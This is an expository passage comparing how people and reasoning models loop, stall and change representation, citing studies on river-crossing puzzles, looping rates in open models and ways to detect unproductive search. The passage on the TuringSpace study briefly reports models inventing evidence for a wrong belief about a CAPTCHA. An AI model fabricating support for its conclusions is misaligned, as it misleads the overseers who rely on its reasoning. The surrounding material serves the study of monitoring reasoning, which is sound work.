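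Depth-first search follows each branch to its end before trying the next, so it returns to its starting point whenever it finishes a branch there. The solver may describe that position in the same words each time, but it has ruled out one more branch. On a finite tree these returns must end, whereas a loop can go on forever.

*Recognition-based Problem Solving* (Howes, 1993) describes a program that distinguishes looping from backing up without keeping a list of its route. In the paper's example, the program starts at point U, moves to B and then to F, and takes an untried link that leads back to U. It recognises U as a place it has visited and, since it did not get there by backing up, treats the arrival as a loop. It then steps back to F and stores a rule against taking that link from F again, so it is at an old position with new knowledge. In the Game of 24 trace, by contrast, the solver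 learned nothing from its second visit to {24, 2, 9}.

### People crossing rivers and pouring water

Psychologists have studied revisits mostly with river-crossing puzzles. In the standard version, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, gave 120 students one of three versions and recorded every move. They also wrote a program to predict the moves, then ran it again without its memory for visited states.

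| Version | Shortest solution | People's average | Program | Program without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | 16.6 | 17.3 | 23.9 |
| 4 pairs, boat for 3 | 9 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 22.6 |
| 5 pairs, boat for 3 | 11 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 34.2 |

The boat changes banks on every move, so each legal move takes the solver either one step nearer the goal or one step further away. Half of the moves beyond the minimum must therefore have led away from the goal, or about 2.8 moves per person in the standard puzzle and 8.6 in the version with five pairs. The positions in the standard puzzle form almost a single line, so nearly all of the moves away from the goal in that version returned to a position the person had already visited.

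This can happen halfway through the standard puzzle, when one missionary and one cannibal are on the near bank and two of each are on the far bank with the boat. Only two moves are legal. The solver can bring back two missionaries, which undoes the last move, or one missionary and one cannibal, which leads to the solution. Both moves return two people, so a solver who relies on counting how many have crossed can't tell them apart and has to remember the last move to avoid undoing it.

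Schmalhofer and Polson's program assumes that people remember some of the states they have visited, but not many. Its working memory holds the last move and up to three candidates for the next. Each time it leaves a state, it has a 0.30 probability of storing that state in long-term memory, and it rejects moves that lead to a stored state. It also has rules against undoing the last move and against returning to the start. Without long-term memory, the program needed four to seven more moves than the full version, and it also needed more moves than people did. The researchers chose 0.30 because it made the program's moves fit earlier data. They did not ask people which states they remembered, so the figure is an indirect estimate.

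In an earlier experiment, Schmalhofer and Polson gave another 120 students the version with five pairs. Two of the three groups saw every possible move and its result on the screen. All three groups averaged between 27 and 28 legal moves and took about the same time per move, so people apparently ignored the extra display. The display didn't show which positions the person had already visited, so the experiment didn't test whether that information would have prevented revisits.

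The program built on several models from the 1970s. The first was for water-jug puzzles, in which the solver pours water between jugs of different sizes until each holds a set amount, and can easily pour it back. Atwood and Polson (1976), in *A process model for water jug problems*, found that a model could account well for people's behaviour by choosing one move at a time, without planning ahead or setting subgoals. The model also tracked how familiar each state was, and the more familiar a state, the less likely the model was to choose it.

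In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977) extended this model to four river-crossing puzzles with the same structure but different cover stories. The model has three stages, which combine means-ends heuristics, assumptions about memory and a check for illegal moves. The cover story strongly affected how many illegal moves people tried but not how many legal moves they needed. Revisits therefore seem to depend on the puzzle's structure rather than on how people picture it. In *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, Simon and Reed (1976) fitted a simulation to the same kind of puzzle to explain how people's performance changed when they received a hint or solved the puzzle a second time.

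According to Schmalhofer and Polson, each earlier river-crossing model succeeded on only one problem, and the model by Jeffries and colleagues needed contrived additions to fit the five-pair version. Schmalhofer and Polson's program predicted all three versions with a single set of parameters, so its assumptions about memory have better support.

People revisit positions, but they seldom get stuck for long. In *The Strategic Use of Memory for Frequency and Recency in Search Control*, Howes and Payne (2001) watched people search mazes of words five levels deep, where each choice led to two more and a button let them go back. Everyone found the target without searching the same wrong branch more than a handful of times.

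### How often reasoning models loop

Many reasoning models loop far more persistently than this. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on the 60 AIME mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

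For every problem, model and temperature, the researchers collected 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times. The table shows the share of looping responses at temperature 0 for six of the models and the result of a looser test.

| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
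| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

The other three, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two versions of Phi-4, looped in 43% to 54% of responses on the stricter test. Every model looped less as the temperature rose.

Within each family in the table, larger models looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning that their developers trained them on traces from a larger teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher. The smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%, and Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of loops. The patterns for size and distillation also held on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science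 questions.

Models mostly looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more often on easier problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it. In those cases, the text looped after the search had ended.

### Two mechanisms on a star-shaped graph

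Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task to find out how imperfect learning produces loops. The model receives a graph in which a start point connects to a hub, and five paths lead outwards from the hub. It has to walk from the start to a goal at the end of one of these paths. All the steps are easy to learn except the choice at the hub, where the model must work out which path leads to the goal.

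In the first experiment, the example walks took a correct step 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. A model that learned this perfectly would always move forward at temperature 0. But a model that cannot tell the five paths apart will spread the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Jumping back is then the most probable option, and at temperature 0 the model takes it every time. More generally, if the example walks jump back with probability *p* and the model confuses the right step with *n* − 1 others, each of these *n* steps gets probability (1 − *p*)/*n*. At temperature 0, the model loops whenever this is smaller than *p*.

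The trained models behaved much as this predicts. At temperature 0 they went back and forth between start and hub, and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, well below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the models learned which path to choose at the hub and the loops disappeared. Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion.

The same figures show why a higher temperature removes loops without curing their cause. At temperature *T*, the model picks each option with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. In the idealised case the chances at the hub are:

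| Temperature | Jump back to start | Take the right path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1 the model rarely jumps back many times in a row, so it no longer gets stuck in a loop, but it still hasn't learned which path is right. Raising the temperature can at most make all six options equally likely, so the model will never pick the right one more than one time in six. In a version of the task where the example walks sometimes tried a wrong path and started again, the trained model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within the length limit in only 72.25% of cases. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models, which are real students, wrote longer responses than their teacher even at temperatures where they hardly looped.

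The second mechanism does not require a difficult choice. Each example walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and started again if the path was wrong. The trained model learned nearly equal probabilities for the five paths, but with small errors that persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0, these errors determine which path the model takes. It went down its most probable path 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases.

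At least some of the model's preference did not come from copying its own last choice, because its second favourite, which it never took, was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the hub. Raising the temperature worked well in this experiment because the errors were small. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and responses were as short as a perfect learner's.

Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths worked even better. At temperature 0, the model then never revisited a path and always reached the goal. In the original walks, earlier failures did not affect the next choice, so the model had no examples of avoiding a failed path.

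Once a loop has begun, repetition also strengthens it. In real models, confidence in the next token grows as the same text recurs. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a model on data in which one example in a thousand was a pure loop. These examples were too rare to change how the model usually began, but the longer it looped, the closer its probability of looping again came to 1.

These figures come from a version of the study that corrected a fault in how the small models were trained. The main conclusions did not change. It is less certain that the graph results apply to real models, because nobody can list all the options a reasoning model has at a given moment. However, two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B fit the mechanisms. In one, about pairing letters into words, the model repeatedly restated that each word is a sorted pair. The researchers cut the trace just before the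 final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. In the other trace, about numbers divisible by 22, the model kept making the same mistake, reaching the same contradiction and starting again.

### Loops of digits and loops of statements

A later study, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict the finding about size. It reports no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. Duan, Pang and colleagues built a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require long exact arithmetic, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others involve puzzles or logical paradoxes. *Circular Reasoning* distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement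 loops, in which sentences repeat.

Separating the two kinds of loop removes much of the conflict. Statement loops became rarer with size, falling from 44.9% to 37.1% and 36.0% in the distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from 10.4% to 5.4% and 4.3% in three sizes of Qwen3. Numerical loops became more common with size in Qwen3, so the totals hide this decline. The researchers' main counterexample on distillation is a distilled model with 8 billion parameters that looped less than Qwen3-8B. The two models are the same size, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that students loop more than their own teachers.

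Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, and models without reasoning training produced them on fewer than 3% of the test problems. They were also rare in the strongest commercial models tested. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had statement loops on 0.29% of problems and numerical loops on 4% to 5%. Neither looped on ordinary mathematics and science questions. The high rates in both studies came from small open models, often run at unfavourable settings, so an overseer of a leading model should expect far fewer loops.

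Duan and colleagues also found that models begin to loop before their text repeats. They grouped sentences by the model's internal activity as it wrote them, and found that the trace began to cycle through the same groups while the wording still varied. A detector based on this shift predicted between 64% and 76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but with many false alarms. An overseer who has only the trace could not use it, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

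### Forgetting and repeating

People and models seem to loop for nearly opposite reasons. In the river-crossing programs, a person revisits a position partly because they have forgotten most earlier ones, and remembering a position makes them less likely to return to it. A reasoning model usually still has the earlier visit in its context, and the repeated text makes another repetition more likely.

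The difference suggests two tests. Giving people a written list of the states they have reached should reduce their loops, and would also test the memory explanation of backtracking. For a model, replacing the repeated passages with a short note that the approach failed should work better than such a list.

Howes and Payne's first simulation of their maze searchers failed in a way that resembles a looping model. The program gave each option a single score for how often and how recently it had come up. On later trials it preferred options with high scores, since these might have led to the target before. But an option could also score highly because the program had wrongly chosen it many times, and the program could then keep choosing it forever. It stopped getting stuck once the researchers had it use frequency and recency separately, so that it could distinguish a choice made on this attempt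 from one made on an earlier attempt. To avoid a loop, a solver must both remember a visit and treat that memory as a reason to go elsewhere.

Models can learn to do this, as their preference for untried paths in the graph task shows. They can also forget, as people do, if the software running them discards earlier text. This is especially likely for tool-using agents, because they often work through many separate calls and the software may not pass their earlier reasoning back to them, as in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. An agent that repeats a failed command may have lost the record of the failure, or may have the record and repeat the command anyway. An overseer can find out which by checking what text the agent received.

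### A procedure for detecting loops

A detector has to track what the solver has learned as well as what it has written. The definition of a loop leads to the following procedure:

1. Split the trace into steps, each of which applies one operator or draws one conclusion.
2. Write the position after each step in a standard form, so that "36, 2 and 6" matches "6, 2, 36" and two wordings of the same claim count as one. For an agent, include the relevant state of its files and tools.
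3. Keep a record of the facts established, the operators tried from each position, how they turned out, and the methods used for any checks.
4. When the solver returns to an earlier position, compare the record with what it contained at the last visit. A new fact, a newly excluded option or a check by an independent method counts as something new.
5. Count the returns in a row that add nothing. Reset the count to zero when something new appears, and raise a flag when it reaches a set number, such as three.

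Step 4 should compare the records only after the solver has acted from the old position. Otherwise a useful return could count as empty before the solver tries a different operator.

Text matching is much simpler, but it misses some loops and reports others that aren't there. A solver who correctly writes 1/7 to 500 decimal places repeats the digits 142857 throughout. Every run of 30 digits occurs at least 78 times, so the 30-gram test would report a loop if it treated each digit as a token. The procedure would not, because each digit fills a new decimal place. Looser matching adds more false alarms. The 10-gram test raised QwQ-32B's measured looping rate from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser test had flagged and found that nearly all contained harmless repetition, such as a long expression copied from line to line.

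A test that requires 20 exact matches would miss the loop in the divisibility by 22 problem, where the model repeated its mistake only about five more times and in varying words. The procedure would have flagged this loop at the third return that produced no new conclusion. But it would have reset its count soon afterwards, when the model escaped by making a different mistake about the sum of the digits. The procedure checks whether a conclusion is new but not whether it is true, so it will never flag a solver who keeps making new mistakes.

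## Stalls and changes of representation

A stall is search that keeps producing new steps without getting closer to a solution. A solver who makes a different mistake every time may be stalled, but is not in a loop. To detect a stall, an observer needs a progress test, which is a rule for deciding whether the latest steps have helped. Even a perfect solution can go for some time without reducing the measured distance to the goal. The obvious test, which reports a stall when that distance has not shrunk for some time, can therefore report one when the solver is on track.

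### Why simple progress tests fail

The table shows progress through the shortest solutions to the standard river-crossing puzzle, with three missionaries and three cannibals, and the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. Progress is the number of people on the far bank or discs on the goal spindle.

| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
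| People across | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Discs on the goal spindle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | | | |

In the river puzzle, the count reaches four after the fifth move and doesn't exceed four until the ninth. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver puts the smallest disc on the goal spindle and soon has to take it off. A test that allowed three moves without a new best would report a stall in both solutions, although neither contains a wasted move.

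Allowing more time only postpones the problem. Suppose the test counts a disc only when it and every larger disc are on the goal spindle. With eight discs, the largest cannot move until the 128th move, so the test would show no progress for the first 127 moves of the shortest solution.

The minimum number of moves remaining is a better measure, since it falls by one with every move in the table. But an observer must know the whole space to calculate it, and it doesn't reflect what the solver learns. In the classical theory, a state is what the solver knows, so a test that fits the theory should check whether the solver has learned anything that shortens the remaining search. That is hard to judge, because a solver can keep learning new facts that don't help.

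With a model, researchers can cut the trace at any point, let the model continue from there many times, and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer as a measure of progress. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorts wrong traces by whether the right answer is still within reach at each point. In more than half of them, it was out of reach from the start. In the next largest group, it went out of reach at a particular step, and in the rest it stayed within reach to the end.

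This kind of measure also shows that successful reasoning can retreat from the correct answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses the term "detour success" for cases where the correct answer stops being the model's dominant answer for a while, then becomes dominant again. According to *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average accuracy rises with more reasoning, but individual traces switch between right and wrong answers more often than randomness in the model's output would explain. Stopping a model whenever its answer got worse would therefore cut off some traces that would have recovered.

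Testing continuations takes a lot of compute, and small samples are unreliable. If 5% of continuations from some point succeed, a batch of 20 will contain no success about 36% of the time. The test also requires knowing the right answer, which an overseer usually doesn't.

### A problem that needs no search

Sometimes a solver stalls because the problem space is a poor one. Simon and Newell give the example of a tennis club with 109 entries for a knockout tournament. Players meet in pairs, the losers drop out, and the winners pair off again until one player is left. The club wants pairings that require as few matches as possible.

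A solver might represent the problem as a choice among all possible brackets, but there are far too many to search. Working through one of them, round by round, gives 54 + 27 + 14 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 108 matches. This doesn't rule out a better bracket, so the solver might keep trying others.

Representing the problem as counting the losers makes it much easier and removes the need for search. Every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every bracket takes 108 matches.

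Critics can use such examples against the classical theory. The theory explains how people search a problem space once they have one, but in these examples the hard part is finding the right space. If the same is true of many difficult problems, the theory leaves out the most interesting part of solving them.

Simon and Newell, who had already conceded this gap, replied that people construct a space from available information. Their 1972 book lists possible sources, including the task instructions, experience with the same or similar tasks, and general procedures in long-term memory for building and modifying spaces. On this view, finding a representation is the same kind of information processing as problem solving, and psychologists can study it with the same methods, though most of that work had yet to be done at the time.

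### The mutilated checkerboard

Craig Kaplan and Simon tried to fulfill that promise in *In Search of Insight* (1990), using a puzzle that people nearly always represent badly at first. An eight-by-eight checkerboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62 squares. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board.

Most people start by placing dominoes. Every attempt fails, but there are so many possible arrangements that these failures don't prove a covering is impossible. The complete board has 12,988,816 coverings. One of Kaplan and Simon's participants, a graduate student in chemical engineering, spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. A progress test based on the number of arrangements ruled out would have shown steady progress throughout.

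Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes cannot cover the remaining board.

Kaplan and Simon gave four groups different boards. The first had blank squares and the second had coloured ones. The third had the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and the fourth had "bread" and "butter", which people readily think of as a pair. The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle about twice as fast as the blank-square group and needed an average of one hint, compared with 3.14. The other two groups fell in between.

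Kaplan and Simon interpret this as search at a higher level. A solver who gives up on placing dominoes starts searching for a new representation, and what the solver notices narrows that search. A particularly useful heuristic is to look for what stays the same across failed attempts. On this board, for example, the two squares left over always have the same colour. The heuristic would also help with the tournament, where every bracket gives 108.

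The experiment shows convincingly that people change their representation sooner when the relevant feature is easy to notice. It is weaker evidence that they search through a space of representations. The bread-and-butter board makes the feature they need so obvious that they might simply recognise it without searching. It is also unclear what the states and operators in such a space would be, and unless they are defined, a psychologist could describe almost any change of mind as search.

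### When people decide that an approach has failed

Kaplan and Simon's account leaves open when a person gives up on the first representation. In *Information Processing and Insight*, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001) offered an answer based on the nine-dot problem. The solver must draw four connected straight lines that pass through all nine dots in a three-by-three square. The lines must extend beyond the square, and very few people find the solution within a few minutes.

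According to MacGregor and colleagues, people choose each line by hill climbing, trying to cross as many new dots as possible. They also apply a criterion of progress, which requires a line to cross at least as many new dots as the remaining lines need to average. They look for a different kind of move only when no available line meets this criterion.

The table applies the criterion to someone who starts at a corner and draws around the edge of the square.

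| Line | New dots needed | New dots crossed | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 | Yes |
| Second | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Third | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Fourth | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 | No |

The solver gets no warning until the last line. Someone who can plan several lines ahead will discover the failure earlier and have more time to look for an alternative. The criterion also fails one line sooner if the first line is a diagonal through the middle, because a solver who stays inside the square can then cross two dots with the second line but only one with the third.

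MacGregor and colleagues tested this by drawing the first line for people. Some received the diagonal, which stays inside the square, and others received a line that extended beyond it. The diagonal helped more, as the theory predicted, even though the other line might seem the better hint because it shows that leaving the square is allowed.

Failing to meet the criterion prompts people to look for something new but doesn't show them what it is. In the nine-dot problem, many people see that they will miss one dot but never draw a line outside the square. The theory also depends on people being able to count what is left. This is easy with dots and lines, but someone proving a theorem or designing a bridge has no comparable number to check.

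### Students who don't look up from their work

Alan Schoenfeld, whose scheme of episodes researchers now apply to model traces, studied how people check their progress on problems that have no such number. He recorded students and mathematicians working on unfamiliar mathematics problems and paid particular attention to the moments between episodes, when a solver might ask whether the current approach was worth continuing.

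In one session from Schoenfeld's *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), two students had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle. They guessed, correctly, that it is equilateral. They then spent most of their 20 minutes calculating its area, which could not have shown that this triangle was the largest. When Schoenfeld asked afterwards how the area would have helped them, they couldn't say.

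Schoenfeld's *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) describes more than a hundred recordings of high-school and college students working on problems. In roughly 60% of attempts, they read the problem, quickly picked a direction and pursued it regardless of how it was going. After his course on problem solving, in which he kept asking students what they were doing and why, the figure fell below 20%.

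Schoenfeld's main contrast is with a mathematician who worked on a difficult geometry problem after years away from the subject. The mathematician spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem before committing to an approach. He had plenty of unpromising ideas, but he commented on his progress throughout and dropped the bad ones quickly. Schoenfeld concluded that the expert's advantage was in managing what he knew. One mathematician is a small sample, and experts also know more mathematics, which must make it easier to tell a bad idea from a good one. The change in the students after the course is better evidence that reviewing one's progress is a skill in its own right.

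### Schoenfeld's episodes in model traces

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, from December 2025, looks for the same episodes in models. The researchers collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 gave each sentence one of eight labels. It agreed with human labellers on 86% of the 7,067 sentences they had also labelled.

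Reasoning models mostly analysed and planned early, calculated in the middle, and checked their work towards the end. To find out which patterns accompany correct answers, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five open models, using the share of each episode and the number of transitions between each pair of episodes as features. The table shows the strongest associations with exploring. Its last column, calculated from the fitted weights, gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer are multiplied when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

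| Feature of the trace | Weight | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, then monitoring | +0.41 | × 1.51 |
| Exploring, then analysing | +0.31 | × 1.36 |
| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 | × 0.66 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 | × 0.64 |
| Share of text spent exploring | −0.54 | × 0.58 |

This resembles Schoenfeld's result, in that long exploration goes with failure and stopping to monitor goes with success, but "monitor" means something different here. In the labelling guide, it covers only short remarks with little content, such as "Hmm" or "Let me think", and remarks that evaluate earlier steps mostly belong to other categories. The mathematician's comments on his progress would therefore often count as verifying or analysing. Verifying straight after exploring has a negative weight. The researchers suggest that these models are checking ideas they haven't yet worked out.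 Alternatively, the label may pick up remarks that an idea is bad, because the guide's examples of verification include noticing a contradiction.

The weights also don't show what causes success because, as with switching between lines of reasoning, hard problems may produce both the exploring and the failures. The fitted model kept 50 features for only 500 traces, so any single weight is uncertain. Schoenfeld's episodes could last for minutes, and a solver who spends 15 minutes on a pointless calculation is easy to spot on his timelines. But single-sentence labels would record that calculation as a long run of "implement", the same as a useful one.

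### Trapped near almost-correct answers

The failed attempts in this section look nearly complete. The dominoes leave two squares uncovered, and the four lines miss one dot. But the solver has to undo most of the work to get any further. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that some AI models slow down in such places.

Lai and colleagues studied recurrent models, which reason by repeatedly applying the same computation to a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes a tentative answer. The model has finished when its answer stops changing. They kept the model and the puzzle fixed, varied the hidden state's starting values across a 200-by-200 grid, and recorded how many rounds the model took to finish from each point.

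On easy puzzles, the model took about equally long from nearby starting points, but on hard ones a tiny change in the starting point could make it take many times longer. The map of fast and slow starting points had the intricate, repeating structure of a fractal. The slow runs lingered near saddle points. A saddle point resembles a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down from either side slows almost to a stop before it falls into a valley. The hidden states at these points decoded to answers that were nearly right, such as a maze path with a dead end or a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit.

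A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose that the model's distance from the exact balance point grows by half in each round, and that it escapes when the distance reaches 1. The number of rounds is then

ln(1/*d*) ÷ ln(1.5),

where *d* is the initial distance. If *d* is 0.01, the model escapes after about 11 rounds. If *d* is 0.0001, it takes about 23, and a model that started exactly at the balance point would never leave.

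Lai and colleagues also trained a small model to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model settled permanently on wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, it abruptly began to solve the systems, and the wrong answers became saddle points, which delayed the model but which it could escape. A slow period near a wrong answer can therefore indicate that the model is able to leave it.

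Lai and colleagues describe such slowdowns as an inevitable result of hard problems in modern AI models, but they tested only small models that reason in hidden states, on Sudoku, mazes, Countdown and visual puzzles. The only language model had 140 million parameters, and none of the experiments examined the kind of written traces that reasoning models produce. They also excluded any set of runs in which more than 1% reached the limit on rounds, or in which fewer than 90% arrived at the model's final answer. The main results therefore concern temporary delays and provide little evidence about stalls that never end.

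Two studies of written reasoning describe something similar, though neither shows that the cause is the same. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* defines a trap as an early error that the model never corrects, even though it later reflects, checks its work and tries alternatives. The study found traps in 89% of failures on a set of mathematics problems that the researchers had selected, so the figure may not hold for mathematics in general. Their remedy is to cut the trace just before the error and have the model start again from there, which makes sense if the faulty text is holding the model back.

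*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Models often began with a wrong belief about how the puzzle worked, and more than four fifths of their reasoning was based on such a belief. They switched to the right belief in only 6.5% of attempts, and they nearly always did so after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In 19.8% of failed attempts, the model worked out the correct solution and supported it with some evidence, but usually went back to its first belief. Models tended to invent evidence for the wrong belief, especially when they had worked out the right belief or reasoned for longer.

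In MacGregor and colleagues' terms, these models reacted to failure only when it was complete, although they had reasons to change approach much sooner. People who draw around the edge of the nine dots also discover late that their approach fails, but in their case every earlier line was good enough.

This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abandon promising lines of reasoning too early, because a solver can switch between lines of reasoning many times without changing the representation they share. The chemical engineering student must have tried many arrangements of dominoes, all within one problem space. Such a solver would look flexible if flexibility were measured by counting changes of approach.

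### Solving before representing

If models rarely replace a bad representation, their first choice of representation matters a great deal. In the model traces that Li and colleagues labelled, models most often began with forward chaining, which means working step by step from the given facts towards an answer. They did so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. The sequence most strongly associated with success began instead with selective attention, or picking out the relevant features of the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that models often start building a solution before they have represented the problem, much as Schoenfeld's students did.

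Story problems, which wrap a calculation in a short narrative, are an exception to this pattern. On these, successful people and successful models both began with forward chaining. Picking out features is also only a first step towards a new representation. Someone could carefully note the number of players and the rules of the tournament and still compare brackets.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that needed no special knowledge: ten story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases with several competing interests. The 236 people who worked on these problems produced 1,346 think-aloud traces, and 15 models each produced one trace per problem, for a total of 450. The rest of the 192,000 model traces have no human counterpart. Of these, 18,000 are curated examples for image problems, partly written from templates and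 polished by other models.

### Coherent but wrong

The most important result for an overseer is that correct and incorrect traces differ less in models than in people. Li and colleagues scored each trace from 0 to 2 for logical coherence and adjusted the scores for length. People's correct traces were 77% more coherent than their incorrect ones, and the gap in models was less than a quarter as large. Remarks about managing or judging their own thinking, such as saying that they were not good at this type of problem, took up 25% of people's reasoning in incorrect traces and 17% in correct ones. Models showed no significant difference.

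Wrong human traces therefore often sound incoherent, while wrong model traces usually read smoothly. Li and colleagues suggest that language models produce consistent text by default, even when the reasoning has failed. But part of the pattern in the human traces may arise because paid online participants who make little effort tend to give answers that are both incoherent and wrong, and because speech is messier than writing.

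Checking was somewhat more informative. Models spent a smaller share of their reasoning on verifying steps and evaluating progress in incorrect traces than in correct ones. But they checked much less when a problem had no definite answer. From the story problems to the open-ended cases, their score for evaluating progress fell by 0.72 points, compared with 0.08 for people, and their score for verifying steps fell by 0.76, compared with 0.16. Models seem to check mainly where they can recompute an answer, so they check least on the problems where a stall is hardest to notice.

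Reformulating the problem, the label closest to a change of representation, became more common on the open-ended cases by almost the same amount in people (0.46) and models (0.48). Li and colleagues' data therefore don't support the claim that models reformulate problems less than people do, although the label doesn't indicate whether the new formulation was any better.

### What changed between the two versions

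The first version of the study, from November 2025, drew a starker contrast between people and models. It compared models with only 54 human traces and concluded that people organise their reasoning in nested levels and monitor it, while models rely on "shallow forward chaining". Those traces probably came from a pilot, described in the current version, in which 18 participants could use web search and notes.

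The larger comparison supports only part of that conclusion. Forward chaining is one of the best predictors of success in both people and models, so it is not a shortcut specific to models. On the 30 shared problems, the most successful sequences for people and models have five of their seven elements in common. Li and colleagues also now adjust for length, because longer traces contain more of nearly everything and the models' traces were longer (a median of 475 words, compared with 326 for people). The difference in monitoring on open-ended problems remains. The new data also show a difference in coherence between right and wrong traces, which required many human traces of both kinds to detect.

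### Telling models how to organise their reasoning

Li and colleagues then tested whether models would do better if told to follow a successful sequence. For each of 11 problem types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the sequence into written instructions, which the researchers placed before the problem. Each of the 15 models attempted 50 problems of each type, half of which it had originally answered correctly. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

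| Models, ranked by accuracy without guidance | All problems | Open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +5.3 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Bottom five | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The largest gain, 18.8 points, was for the top five models on dilemmas. Dilemmas have no single right answer, and an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 judged it at least as good as a reference answer. Telling a model to consider a problem in several phases may make its answers look more thorough to such a judge without making them better.

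The first version's summary reported gains of up to 60% relative to the original accuracy, which is 30 percentage points for a model starting at 50%. The way the sample was chosen also creates a statistical problem. A strong model will often solve a problem on a second try after failing it once, and a weak model will often fail a problem it has already solved. If researchers choose a sample that is half right and half wrong and run it again, strong models will therefore tend to improve and weak ones to get worse, even without guidance. Most figures in the first version's results are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the baseline were the same 25 correct answers out of 50 that the researchers had used to choose the sample.

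The current version seems to have a better baseline, since the top five models scored 59.0% without guidance, rather than the 50% built into the sample. With guidance, they scored 64.3%. The loss among the weaker models comes mostly from the two smallest, each with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 9.5 and 13.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of following a plan with several phases. This is plausible, since the instructions ran to as many as 1,215 words, and a small model had to follow them while solving the problem.

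## Subgoals and goal drift

A plan with several phases works only if the solver returns to the main goal after each phase. In the classical theory, a solver can do this by keeping a goal stack, a list in which each new goal serves the one before it. If a model's reasoning showed such a list, an overseer could try to trace each step up to the assigned goal, and a step that didn't connect to that goal might be a sign of drift. But people often solve problems without mentioning any subgoals, and researchers have mostly measured drift by what AI agents do rather than by how the steps in their reasoning connect.

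### A goal stack for the Tower of Hanoi

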